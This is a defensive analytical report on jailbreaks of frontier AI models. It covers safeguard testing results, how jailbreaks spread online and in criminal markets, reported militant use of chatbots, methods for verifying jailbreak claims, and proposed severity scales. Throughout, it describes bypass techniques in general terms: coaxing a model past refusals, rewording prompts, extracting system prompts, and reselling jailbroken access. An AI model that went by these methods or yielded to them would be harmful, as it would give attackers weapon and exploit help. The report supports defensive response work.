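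The competition data can't establish that cause, and Davies called the capability benchmark flawed. But rich companies tend to build the most capable models and can also spend the most on safeguards, which should have inflated the correlation. Later results also suggest that greater capability doesn't reliably make a model harder to jailbreak. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's biology jailbreaks, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains. GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra but, before OpenAI adjusted it, was easier to jailbreak.

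Hours are a rough unit, as Davies acknowledged. They depend on the attacker and what they already know. Davies also expected attackers to keep improving, in which case seven hours of work in 2026 is a tougher test than it was in 2025.

According to The Decoder, the institute more recently needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The similarity to the earlier seven hours doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the models, the access and possibly the domains were different.

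### Clean and broken at the same time

Two groups tested GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of each other and got opposite results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the week of 13 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that the UK institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to then, often within hours. Some of them worked for long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

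The institute had advantages that neither FAR.AI nor a criminal would have. OpenAI showed it the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the system that judges answers, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time. This access suits a developer's aim of finding weaknesses faster than outsiders do. The institute's experts could also learn from each failure, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks by launch, so FAR.AI may have tested a somewhat stronger system. The institute still expected more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

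OpenAI had itself spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks, equivalent to about 80 years on a single GPU. It also avoided a common weakness in this kind of test by measuring what the jailbroken model could accomplish, using a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks called CyberGym. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% under OpenAI's best universal jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks using the same jailbreak. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none with that jailbreak.

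The fall from 10% to zero shows that OpenAI fixed the attack it was looking at, but it is weak evidence about attacks OpenAI hadn't found, and the institute kept finding those. They were in cybersecurity, perhaps partly because OpenAI's monitoring system missed more there. The system card reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology content but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content.

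Four private red-teaming organisations with similar inside access also tested the model for more than a month. OpenAI reports that, before launch, it dealt with everything they found.

### Fable 5 before its launch

In June, Anthropic reported that participants in an external bug bounty for Fable 5 had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long tasks either, although Anthropic said the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round. An unnamed partner sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

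The institute's partial progress is probably the most important item in that list, because a small expert team with little time got partway to something that a much longer bounty never produced. Anthropic didn't say how far the team got.

Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns, rewinding and starting again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier public Claude models did. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic tasks, which suggests that some succeeded on the simple ones. A separate chart shows Fable 5 making no progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in that evaluation was trying to evade the safeguards, so it doesn't show how well they resist jailbreaks.

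Three days after launch, the US government restricted the model over Amazon's report. This is consistent with the bounty result, because the bounty tested for universal jailbreaks, and a bypass can alarm a government without being universal. Judging how serious a given bypass is takes a separate assessment. Many people who read "no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours" will have understood it as "nobody can get past this", which the test couldn't support.

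### What a clean test supports

If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once every T hours of searching, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000/T). This is below 5% only when T is less than about 330. Finding none in the bounty's 1,000 hours is therefore good evidence that people like those participants need more than 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. If the average were 500 hours, the chance of finding none would have been about 14%.

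For one person, 330 hours is about eight weeks of full-time work, and many attackers would give up. For a hundred people it is one evening. A popular model attracts far more than a hundred curious people on its first day, which is how a long private test can come before a very short public one. OpenAI told SC Media that GPT-5 had gone through about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before its release in August 2025. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day. (Whether any of those jailbreaks was universal is another matter.)

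The calculation also wrongly treats all hours as equal. An hour from the UK institute's team, which can see the classifiers' verdicts, is probably worth many hours from a bounty hunter who sees only refusals.

If a test finds no jailbreak, the developer can claim only that specific testers, with a specific amount of time and access, looked for a certain kind of jailbreak in certain domains and didn't find one. If the test also compared models, the developer can add that its model held up better than another under the same attacks, which is the best-supported part of FAR.AI's results. The developer can't claim that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic and OpenAI both concede that some probably do.

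A clean result also applies only to the version of the safeguards that was tested. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, and Anthropic loosened the biology classifier in August. Anyone who cites the July result for the loosened classifier is assuming that the change let through only harmless requests, and only a new test could check that.

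## Tracking how jailbreaks spread after a launch

Once a model is public, the developer can no longer choose who attacks it or read the attackers' notes. A jailbreak may stay with the person who found it, or one popular post may spread it to thousands of people. The response team has to work out which is happening, mostly from what people choose to post.

### From one finder to many copies

The most detailed record of how jailbreaks spread is now old. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets.

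A jailbreak usually started on Reddit or Discord. If it worked, other people copied it, changed the wording and took it elsewhere. The earliest and most widespread family of prompts appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit communities and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days behind. In September 2023, however, websites became the main place for sharing them.

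Most jailbreaks did not spread widely. Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts by similarity of wording into 131 families, and about 91% had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared a small family in two places over 42 days. The 11 larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. The researchers suspect that the larger families lasted because they worked. But part of the difference in duration arises because a family with more posts has more chances of a late one.

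Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. These accounts, about 3.5% of the total, supplied roughly 18% of the jailbreaks. The busiest account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from targeting GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

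Jailbreaks also move between models. The most effective prompts written for ChatGPT got answers to 91% of the forbidden questions on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna, an open-weight model. (Many of those questions were fairly mild, including requests for legal opinions and help with political lobbying, so the percentages don't measure dangerous help.)

More recently, in May 2026, FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked unchanged. According to *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain FAR.AI tried, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

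A fix stops some jailbreaks, but others succeed more often after slight rewording. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. When they reworded a tenth of the text in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

Posts often stay online after the jailbreaks in them stop working. One of the most effective prompts in the 2023 collection stayed online for more than 240 days, so people could still find it, but it may not have worked the whole time. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reports that the security company Bitsight found prompts from 2023 still circulating in its research from July 2025 to July 2026. A search that counts every copy will therefore include many that no longer work.

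Jailbreaks of commercial models now seem to stop working much sooner. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied cybercrime forums and found widespread frustration after late 2024. Users had trouble finding jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots, and the ones they found usually worked for between a few days and a week. This isn't directly comparable with the 208 days above, which measure how long people shared a family of prompts. Many users turned instead to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody can patch a copy on someone else's computer, but these models were slower and generally much weaker.

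### Why launches draw a crowd

A launch gives everyone the same new target at once. People with a collection of old jailbreaks can try them all in an afternoon, and whoever posts the first success gets most of the attention. The developer's filters have also had the least exposure to the public at launch. Serious attackers are also interested because a stronger model may give them help that the previous one couldn't.

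Another cause, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), is that many finders post on X to avoid the confidentiality terms of developers' bounty programmes. The number of public posts after a launch therefore depends partly on how willing finders are to report privately.

Some older evidence suggests that people adapt their jailbreaks to new releases. In the 2023 collection, jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November, the months when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. People may have been writing more elaborate prompts to get past the new safeguards, but three months is weak evidence of a pattern.

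Criminal forums reacted more slowly to ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of jailbreaks and resold OpenAI credit picked up a few months after ChatGPT's release. A team that stopped monitoring after a week would have missed most of it.

### What people reported after each launch

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Shen and colleagues write that jailbreaks spread on Reddit and Discord from that day. They cite earlier work for this because their own collection begins in December. They later confirmed that many of the circulating prompts worked.

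Two people soon claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. One was Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots on X that Anthropic disputed. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny credited prompting methods that used several AI agents, and also released what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The other was a Russian-speaking user of ReHub, a dark-web forum, who posted on 10 June, a day after the launch. According to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*, this user claimed to have extracted the system prompt and used its weaknesses to get round the restrictions on security topics. The post included a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file.

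ZeroFox, a security company, reported the ReHub claim without confirming that the method worked. Extracting a system prompt is fairly weak evidence of a jailbreak, because the prompt isn't a dangerous answer and knowing it doesn't disable the classifiers.

ZeroFox found no jailbreaks for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 offered on the messaging service Telegram. But the day before the launch, one Telegram user claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including Opus 4.8. The user gave no prices, and ZeroFox didn't report any test of the jailbreaks.

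Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after launch, following a different bypass found by Amazon's researchers. A team that watched only X and the criminal forums could have spent those three days on two noisy claims and missed the more important one from Amazon.

The autumn seems to have been quieter. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but gave access to enterprise and security partners first, leaving most paying ChatGPT subscribers waiting, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026). No jailbreak claim about the model appears to have drawn much press coverage. The staged release may be part of the reason, since most amateurs couldn't try the model on the first day. Stronger safeguards could also explain the lack of coverage, as could reporters' waning interest in jailbreak stories.

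| Date | Model | What people reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Jailbreaks spread from release day | Second-hand report; later tests confirmed that many circulating prompts worked |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | At least three groups said they had jailbroken it within a day | Claim |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | An old public jailbreak worked unchanged | Confirmed by FAR.AI's tests |
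| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Posts on X and a dark-web forum soon after launch | Claims; Anthropic disputed the one on X |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Combinations of public techniques produced universal jailbreaks | Confirmed by FAR.AI's tests, which didn't measure circulation |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | No prominent public claim | Nothing to confirm |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks before OpenAI adjusted them | Disclosed by OpenAI; not evidence of circulation |

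The quickest reports are nearly all unconfirmed claims, so a response team will mostly be working with those on launch day. The confirmed findings all come from people who ran tests.

### Talk and trade among criminals

Someone on a criminal forum may mention a jailbreak, offer one for sale, show that it works, or use it in a crime. There is plenty of public evidence of mentions and offers, but much less evidence of successful use.

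Hughes and colleagues have the broadest data. They searched a large archive of underground forums for words related to AI and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers read about 3,200 of them closely. They found many requests for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as unrestricted. They found no significant evidence of novices reporting success with these tools, and many reviewers said the tools were not particularly useful. The self-described developers of one widely reported product eventually conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

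Experienced programmers on the forums did get some use out of AI, mostly for routine coding that needs no jailbreak. A case of criminals using AI therefore doesn't by itself show that safeguards failed, since the model often had no reason to refuse.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale misuse harder for novices. They acknowledge that people with effective methods may have less reason to post about them, but argue that sellers of hacking tools would gladly advertise real successes, so the lack of such advertisements is informative. That argument seems right for people who sell to strangers, but it is much less convincing for organised crime groups and governments, which the study didn't set out to cover.

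The study's main findings also predate the strongest models of 2026. Extending the sample to 10 July 2026 raised the total to 175,290 threads, and discussion of Claude climbed rapidly early in the year. Either forum users had started talking about AI far more, or the archive had grown.

A mention's significance also depends on where it appears. Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web, hosts discussion but no sales, according to *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the forum. A post there can show interest in a jailbreak, but any sale would happen elsewhere.

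Sellers still find customers. In 2025, Greig reported in The Record on sales of tools under the name WormGPT, and quoted an executive at the security company Darktrace who saw a "jailbreak-as-a-service" market emerging. By early 2026, according to the security company Rapid7, many underground AI services offered subscriptions and private customer support. Most appeared to rely on jailbreaks, open-weight models, or a new interface over a commercial product, rather than a model they had built themselves. Such a service can spread the use of a jailbreak without revealing it, because customers see only the answers.

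Other sellers offer access to ordinary accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack AI accounts or exploit free trial credits, then resell the access at a profit. Researchers at Sophos, another security company, saw a seller offering keys that let software connect to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The seller was new to the market, but the offer quickly attracted interest.

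Resold accounts make jailbreaks easier to attempt. Closing an account is a weaker penalty if the attacker can buy another, and an attacker who spreads attempts over ten accounts leaves fewer traces in each. But these sales aren't evidence of a jailbreak, because a resold account doesn't get past a classifier.

### Training inside armed groups

The best evidence of organised sharing outside the forums comes from a study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. In 57 interviews, 27 former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The Islamic State group has reportedly offered training in jailbreaking since 2023, and it taught Boko Haram commanders how to get past safety filters.

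The training came with equipment and money. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports that foreign operatives brought laptops with encryption software and VPNs, which hide a user's location. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the support included paid subscriptions and continued for several years. Different factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people and used the teams' answers in daily operations. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation passes technical skills between its branches. The inference is reasonable, but the interviews covered only Nigeria.

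The former members said the chatbots had helped them plan attacks, fix weapons and design explosives. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes one of them telling Juelich that trial and error can kill, while AI provides accuracy. If that is true, it is real uplift. Novices on the hacking forums, by contrast, found little use for AI. The difference may be that hackers can already get ready-made tools from one another, while a bomb-maker who has to experiment risks being killed.

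The evidence is still testimony from former members, who may exaggerate or misremember and may not have known whether an answer was correct. They also don't all describe jailbreaks. According to ADF Magazine, one told Juelich that members could simply ask how to build a bomb and get a detailed answer, which sounds more like a missing safeguard than a bypassed one. Juelich is careful to say that users got past "some safeguards".

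The study also provides limited evidence about current models. Juelich interviewed people in 2025 and 2026 who had already left the group, so they may have been describing older models with weaker safeguards. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

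Many news outlets covered the study in July and August 2026. A response team that logged each article as a separate sign of militant use would have counted the same 27 people several times.

### What a response team can watch

Public posts from the first days after a launch are worth collecting, even though most will turn out not to matter. For each one, a team can record when it appeared, which model and version it names, which domain it concerns, and whether the author shared a method or only screenshots. Shen and colleagues found that commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked, so the replies can give a team a quick clue before it runs its own tests.

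A jailbreak that turns up in three or four places probably deserves more attention, because the small families in the 2023 collection averaged only two. Following known finders also helps, but a team that had followed all 28 persistent accounts in 2023 would still have seen less than a fifth of the jailbreaks.

Teams also need to check how their search tools skew their view of what people discuss. Hughes and colleagues had a small language model pick out threads about using AI to write code and carry out hacking. Roughly 80% of its picks were relevant, but taken alone they gave a "wholly misleading" view of the forums because they left out other, far more common uses of AI. A team that searches only for jailbreaks will likewise overestimate how common they are. Reading a random sample of threads alongside the search results is slow, but it would show what share of threads discuss jailbreaks.

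Developers need to track old jailbreaks before a launch. The public jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been available since the previous model, and the developer could have tried it on the new one with very little effort.

Closed groups are much harder to observe. In 2023 some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. One family of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. This example understates how secretive closed groups can be, because Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers through a public directory. A class that a foreign trainer teaches in person, on laptops he brought with him, leaves nothing online for researchers to find.

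Serious attackers have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, because it is most useful while the developer doesn't know about it, and posting it can get it patched within days. Someone who wants a reputation will accept that risk, unlike someone planning a crime. Sellers need to advertise, but every new customer makes it more likely that the developer will learn the method.

Public posts are therefore a poor guide to how many people have a working jailbreak. Many of the screenshots posted after a launch may show nothing worse than public information, and people who do have a working jailbreak may not tell anyone. The developer can look for some of those people in its usage logs, unless they run an open-weight model themselves.

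## Checking a claimed jailbreak and grading its severity

People can forge the screenshots that a response team collects after a launch, post the one success among hundreds of failures, or misread their own results. The team therefore has to establish what a jailbreak actually produced before grading its severity. Five checks cover most of this. Each takes more effort than the last, so a claim that fails an early check doesn't take up an hour of a chemist's time.

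### Five checks, cheapest first

The team first finds out which model wrote the text. With Fable 5 this can be unclear, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, whose answer appears in the same conversation. A user who overlooks the notice about the switch, or crops it out of a screenshot, can present Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. The developer can look up the exchange in its logs if the finder supplies an account or a time, but anyone else has to run the prompt again.

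The team needs to rerun the prompt to see whether the result repeats. Models answer with some randomness, so a prompt that fails 199 times in 200 can still produce one alarming screenshot. If the team tries it 20 times and gets nothing, it can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 14%, because a prompt that worked 14% of the time would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But 20 failures don't show that the finder lied. The developer may have changed the filters since, or the finder may have kept part of the prompt private. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends reproducing variants of an attack as well as the original, which would catch some of these cases.

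The team then works out which safeguard the prompt got past. If a model says "I can't help with that" but answers after some coaxing, the prompt has got past only the model's own refusal. If Fable 5 itself answered a question in a blocked domain, its classifiers let the exchange through. Either the prompt evaded them or they correctly classified the exchange as harmless, and the team can tell which only by examining the content of the answer.

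Somebody has to check whether the content a jailbreak produces is correct. This is fairly easy for code, because the team can run it on an isolated machine. In chemistry and biology, an expert has to read the answer, and even an expert may not know whether a procedure works without trying it, which nobody should do for the most dangerous requests.

Finally, the team gives weaker models the same request and searches public sources. If they give the same answer, the jailbreak has provided no uplift. This check comes last because the team first needs to know what the jailbreak's output is and whether that output works.

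### The screenshots from X

Pliny the Liberator's claim about Fable 5 shows how much checking a jailbreak depends on the developer. Anthropic's rebuttal covered three of the five checks. It said that some outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, which addresses the source of the text, and that the rest were public information, which addresses uplift. On the safeguard, it told SecurityWeek that the method coaxed the model into continuing despite its conversational refusals, a weakness it described as longstanding and present in nearly all large language models. Whether the answers were correct matters less if they were already public.

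Anyone with the screenshots and a search engine could test the claim about public sources. The claim about which model wrote what is harder to check, since only Anthropic has the logs. SecurityWeek's account doesn't mention anyone rerunning the prompts, so it remained unclear whether the results could be repeated.

Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is the weakest part of the rebuttal, because a jailbreak that evades the classifiers might also evade whatever software Anthropic used to search the logs. A review that finds nothing therefore mostly rules out successful jailbreaks that were easy to detect.

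Some of the dispute was about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic said that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny's result did not meet that standard. Many security researchers use a looser one, under which getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse is a jailbreak, even if the answer is in any library. Both sides could be right about what happened, in which case the jailbreak was real but its severity was close to zero.

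Pliny had also posted what was supposedly the model's system prompt. In July Anthropic excluded techniques for extracting system prompts from the scope of its cyber safeguards, noting that it publishes those prompts itself.

### The report from Amazon

Amazon's researchers weren't looking for attention, and nobody seems to have disputed their account of what Fable 5 wrote. The model identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one.

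CNAS quotes Anthropic as saying it had only "verbal evidence" of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the US administration, which restricted the model, cited a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic and the administration initially argued about severity without having examined the same evidence. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and ran the comparison with other models.

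| What Fable 5 did in Amazon's report | Models that Anthropic says could do the same |
|---|---|
| Identified a number of vulnerabilities | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Wrote one demonstration of an exploit | Every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

The exploit result is the more striking of the two because all eight named models reproduced the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, which belongs to Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line. If Haiku 4.5 can write the code, an attacker gained nothing by getting it from Fable 5.

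Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product while the product was off the market, so the details deserve some scrutiny. Its post doesn't give how many tries each model needed or how many false alarms it raised. Those numbers matter a good deal for finding vulnerabilities. Suppose Fable 5 reports three flaws in a program, all real, while a weaker model reports 90 suspected flaws that include the same three. Both have "identified" the real flaws, but someone using the weaker model has to pick them out from among 87 false alarms. A fair test would also give every model the same starting material, because a model told to look at the right file has an easier job than one that has to find it.

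These doubts apply much less to the exploit demonstration, where the code either works or doesn't.

Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models. It called the behaviour a borderline case involving routine defensive work and classified it as a minor jailbreak. Minor jailbreaks get into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous cases, without reaching anything the safeguards are mainly meant to block. Anthropic ranks them below harmful narrow jailbreaks and well below universal ones.

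The label "routine defensive work" fits the vulnerability finding better than the exploit code. In a list published days later, Anthropic itself put exploit development in the high-risk class that Fable 5 should block for everyone. But people who report a flaw often attach a short demonstration that it is real, so the same few lines of code can be an attack tool or part of a bug report. The model comparison is better evidence of low severity than the label is.

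The comparison also covers only what Amazon obtained, so it doesn't show whether the same technique could have drawn out something harder with more effort. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed nothing unique suggests that the company looked into this, but the published results are about the flaws in the report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique.

### Answers that only look dangerous

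Researchers have often counted a jailbreak as successful if the model stopped refusing, but this can be badly misleading. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe trying to reproduce a published jailbreak that reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The answers they got were too vague to help anyone.

Souly and colleagues built a benchmark of 313 forbidden questions and a grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise the grader rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, and averages the two. Many jailbreaks with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on models such as GPT-4o. They also found that jailbreaks that were better at defeating refusals tended to make the model less capable, which helps explain the low scores.

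The grader rates how convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct, so a confident answer with the wrong temperature in one step would still score well. Checking correctness directly is difficult because few people know the right answers to forbidden questions, and most of those who do shouldn't publish them.

Nikolić and colleagues (2025) found a way round this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They took harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. They then jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with what it had been before. The "tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

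jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

In tests of eight jailbreaks, the accuracy of answers generally fell, by as much as 92% in the worst case. An attacker who used that jailbreak would get past the refusal and then receive mostly wrong answers.

In 2026 Zhu and colleagues challenged the finding, reporting that the frontier models they jailbroke lost little capability. Developers have measured both large and small losses. The largest loss Anthropic measured on its science test works out to a jailbreak tax of about 57%, while OpenAI's best universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol had a tax of under 1% on cybersecurity tasks.

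The groups probably disagree because they tested different jailbreaks and models. A prompt that hides the request in a convoluted disguise uses up some of the model's ability, and stronger models have more to spare. Attackers who get poor answers from one method will also look for another, so the smallest loss in answer quality among the known methods matters more than the average. In 2024 a team could reasonably guess that a jailbroken answer was worse than a normal one, but with a 2026 model it has to measure whether that is true.

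### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Once a team knows what a jailbreak produces, it still has to decide whether it needs an urgent response. In June, developers and governments had no agreed way to express severity, so they could describe the same finding quite differently. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, prepared with its Glasswing partners. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

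The level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts | Nothing that existing tools can't already do (scores 0) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | A technique that works on many | A technique that works on a single vulnerability (scores 0) |
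| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A public technique, or one so easy to find that it might as well be | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential (scores 0) |

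Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to break into systems, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak takes to use. A jailbreak might take great skill to use and yield something any student could write, or take little skill and yield something that would help an experienced hacker.

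The team adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense because Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. If each extra point stood for a threefold increase in danger, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on two axes would be nine times as dangerous. The idea is roughly that harm equals the help per attack, times the number of possible targets, times how easily and how widely people can do it.

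This also explains why zero uplift needs its own rule. If a jailbreak provides no uplift, the product is zero however easy and widespread the jailbreak is, but a sum would still be positive because of the other three axes. Under Anthropic's rule, a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. A zero on any other axis only means "lowest", and the jailbreak can still be dangerous, as when a secret technique finds one devastating flaw.

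Reviewers can raise the provisional level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three sorts of reason for raising it. A single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, might be alarming enough by itself. There might be no fix available soon. Or the jailbreak might be more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

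According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), Anthropic's worked examples range from CJS-4, for a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, to CJS-0, for a harmless example of SQL injection taken from common tutorials. (SQL injection means slipping commands to a website's database through something like a search box.) Few people would dispute either rating, so the scale's usefulness depends on how well it grades the cases between them.

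In Anthropic's Log4Shell examples, the same finding drops to CJS-0 once every scanner can detect the flaw. The two examples set in December 2021 also show why reviewers can raise the level in the discretionary step. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, so its total might look moderate even though Log4Shell was one of the worst software flaws in years.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would presumably be graded CJS-0. If weaker models can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, the bypass provides no capability gain and the scoring stops there. This grade depends on the comparison with weaker models being accurate.

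A grade also needs a date because a jailbreak's discoverability can change. A jailbreak that one researcher reports privately scores 0 on the discoverability axis, and the same jailbreak gets the maximum score the day somebody posts it. That is sensible, since it has become more dangerous. But a team that files a private report as low severity and leaves it for a month may find that the severity has changed.

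### What the four axes leave out

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale. Three of them match Anthropic's fairly closely: universality, "unlocks" (how dangerous the output is and whether people could get it elsewhere) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak). The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for a single question, for a longer conversation, or for a task in which the model acts on its own for many steps.

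Anthropic's scale has no separate score for depth, although a shallow jailbreak would probably score lower for capability gain or ease. Depth seems worth measuring separately because serious attacks take many steps and a jailbreak can fail halfway. CNAS, citing the Fable 5 model card, also reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-step agent work within days. A team that graded it on the first day would have recorded a shallower jailbreak than the one that existed by the end of the week.

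Neither proposal accounts for where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, argues that a jailbreak that is embarrassing in a customer-service chatbot could be disastrous in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers have to adjust the severity grade themselves, and Resilient Cyber doubts that most will.

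That doubt comes from the history of CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which Anthropic cites as a model. CVSS rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies used those ratings to set repair deadlines, and many companies followed their example. But a CVSS base score measures theoretical severity, not whether attackers are using the flaw or can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision framework that accounts for such factors.

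Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. Jailbreaks have no equivalent yet, and one would need evidence of actual use from developers' logs. Anthropic's plans mention actual use at the top of the scale, where the example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Below that level, the score measures what an attacker could do.

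### Measuring against what attackers already have

The zero-uplift rule makes the baseline the most important part of the scale. The argument for the rule is strong. If Haiku 4.5 will write the same exploit, blocking Fable 5 from writing it doesn't hinder an attacker, but it does deprive defenders of a useful tool. A team with limited time should spend it on jailbreaks that change what attackers can do. If the team graded answers by counting forbidden words, it would spend that time on tutorials instead.

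But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new model gives attackers 10% more help than the one before, and a team always grades jailbreaks against the models already on sale. Each grade would show only a small gain, but after ten releases attackers would be getting about 2.6 times as much help. Five of the eight models that Anthropic named in the Amazon comparison were its own, so the company had raised much of the baseline itself. A team could grade each jailbreak twice, against current tools to guide the response and against the tools of some fixed date to show the total increase since then.

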